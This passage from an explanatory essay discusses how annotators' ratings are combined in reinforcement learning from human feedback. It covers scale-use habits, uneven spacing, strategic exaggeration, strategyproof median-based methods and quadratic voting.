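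Some people use extreme numbers because they find the scale difficult. Barrington-Leigh (2024), in *The econometrics of happiness*, shows that some survey respondents use only the bottom, middle and top of a 0 to 10 scale. This is more common among people with less education, and he links it to difficulty with numbers. Suppose someone would answer 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the full scale. Rounded to the nearest of 0, 5 and 10, these answers become 0, 5, 5 and 10. Their standard deviation rises from 2.2 to 3.5, although the person's opinions are the same.

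The same habit can also hide differences, since answers of 3, 4, 6 and 7 would all become 5. Multiplying an annotator's ratings by a constant cannot recover the distinctions that rounding removed. Barrington-Leigh uses a statistical model that estimates both people's underlying satisfaction and how many of them simplify the scale. This correction removes the apparent negative effect of extra schooling on life satisfaction found in some earlier analyses.

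### Whether people use scales evenly

Even one person's ratings are a poor guide to the strength of their preferences if the steps on their scale are very uneven. In a 2025 working paper from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, Kaiser and Lepinteur tested this with 1,268 people in Britain. They measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the step sizes, divided by its largest possible value. The score is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale.

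They used four methods:

- They asked half the participants to treat a life-satisfaction scale as evenly spaced, and compared their answers with those of people who had no such instruction. The score was 0.105.
- Participants rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and later gave their height in feet and inches. The score was 0.111.
- The same method applied to weight gave 0.151.
- Participants used interactive sliders to show how far apart they thought the points on the scale were. The average score was 0.105, and 42% said that their steps were equal.

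On an 11-point scale, a score of 0.1 could mean that half the steps are 30% larger than average and half are 30% smaller. The larger steps would be nearly twice the size of the smaller ones, though Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild. The four methods also disagreed about which steps were larger, so there is no single correction. Kaiser and Lepinteur consider scores above 0.3 unlikely, because four quite different methods would all have to be biased in the same direction.

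In a June 2026 revision of the paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur add that people space the scale differently, but that these differences are mostly unrelated to their other characteristics. They also now estimate that about 25% of published wellbeing results could change sign if the spacing is uneven to a plausible degree, up from about 20% in the earlier version.

These results support treating a 20-point gap in Eva's ratings as roughly twice a 10-point gap in her own ratings, but not as twice a 10-point gap in Finn's. Everybody uses the scale perfectly evenly in both tables at the start of this section, yet the better output differs between them. A pilot survey of 128 people by the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research organisation, also found tentative evidence of roughly even spacing, but was too small to estimate how far people's scales differ.

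### Exaggerating to gain influence

Annotators may also use extreme ratings on purpose. When a developer takes a plain average, each annotator's influence is proportional to the gap between their ratings. An annotator who honestly rates X 60 and Y 50 can have ten times the influence by reporting 100 and 0. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators can become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers.

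After normalisation, an annotator gains nothing by stretching the whole scale but can still cheat in other ways. Suppose an annotator likes X best and Z least, and thinks Y is the only serious rival to X. The table shows how far the annotator's ratings put X ahead of Y under four methods.

| Ratings of X, Y and Z | Plain average | Range normalisation | z-scores | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
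| Honest: 60, 56, 50 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Stretched: 100, 60, 0 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Rival put last: 100, 0, 50 | 100 | 1.00 | 2.45 | 2 |

Stretching the ratings increases the annotator's influence tenfold under a plain average and has no effect under the other three methods. Putting Y last increases it under all four. With only two options, normalised scores are just votes, and an annotator gains nothing by voting dishonestly.

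Calibration gives annotators who want more influence an incentive to distort their ratings of the reference items. Ben's points counted for eight times as much as Ana's because he rated the good and bad reference answers much closer together than she did. An annotator who recognised the reference answers could rate them almost the same, then use the full slider for everything else. Estimating each annotator's line from ordinary ratings has a similar weakness, since someone could give moderate ratings to uncontroversial outputs and extreme ones where people disagree. Developers can make this manipulation harder by hiding which items set the scale.

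If preference scores are measured in units of choice noise, annotators can gain influence by appearing more decisive than they are. Someone who slightly prefers X, and would normally choose it 60% of the time, can choose it every time. However, each comparison counts as only one choice, which limits the gain more than a slider does.

In theory, exaggeration can do severe damage. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad when a method learns a separate reward function for each annotator and then maximises the annotators' total utility. In their example, this annotator disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

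A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility. This is because a classic voting theorem implies that such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options. That annotator's favourite may be worthless to everyone else, and both fixed options may be worthless to everyone.

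Their proposed compromise fits a reward model to each annotator's comparisons and takes the median of the annotators' weights on each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose three annotators give brevity weights of 1, 2 and 3, so the mean and the median are both 2. If the third annotator instead claims a weight of 30, the mean rises to 11 but the median stays at 2.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, but the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks as they make more comparisons, roughly halving when the number of comparisons quadruples. The guarantee also assumes that the language model can adjust each feature independently, which may fail if, for example, more accurate answers have to be longer. The median protects against exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far an extreme weight is from the rest, so an annotator who really did care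 about brevity ten times as much would have no more influence than before.

Paying people is another option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment rules that make honest reporting worthwhile, including some that work when nobody can check whether an answer is true. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Charging people for influence would also favour those with more money.

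These proofs show what annotators could do, but give little evidence of how often they do it. A crowdworker who will never use the finished system has little reason to distort its training. The risk is greater when feedback comes from users, campaigners or companies with a stake in the result.

### Equal say or more weight for stronger preferences

Even if researchers knew exactly how much Eva, Finn and Gita care, they would still have to decide whether Eva's stronger preference should count for more. Someone who thinks it should would rescale Eva's ratings if her wide spread were a habit and leave them alone if it reflected how much she cared. Someone who wants every annotator to have equal say would rescale them in both cases, so evidence about the cause of the spread wouldn't affect their decision.

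The vote on answer formats badly harmed two screen-reader users and benefited the other three annotators very little, so it is a clear case for counting strength of preference. Defenders of equal say can accept that this result is bad but argue that it calls for protecting the two users' basic interests, for example with a rule that answers must be readable. They need not conclude that stronger feelings always deserve more weight.

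Opponents of weighting can also point out that people's feelings are an unreliable guide to what is at stake for them. Someone who has learned to expect little may react mildly to a serious loss, while someone used to getting their way may be furious about a trivial one. A supporter of weighting can reply that this is a reason to measure people's interests better, and that equal votes completely ignore differences in what people stand to lose.

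Some decisions do not require a single best answer. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether answers to prompts about local life were acceptable, and could accept more than one answer per prompt. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers and three judges. For 79% of the prompts, at least two judges accepted more than one answer. In such cases, a system could offer different acceptable answers without anyone measuring how strongly people preferred each one.

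However, the 79% is weak evidence of shared views, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and judges who accepted answers at random at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. Majority acceptance also does not measure how bad an answer is for the people who reject it.

When a group makes many decisions, quadratic voting offers a compromise between giving everyone an equal say and weighting votes by strength of preference. The number of votes a person gets on a question is the square root of the credits they spend on it. Suppose the five annotators each have 100 credits for the choice of format and several other questions. The three who slightly prefer X spend 1 credit each and get one vote each. The two who cannot read X spend 81 credits each and get nine votes each, so Y wins by 18 to 3. But the two screen-reader users now have only 19 credits each left for the other questions,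 even if those matter just as much to them.
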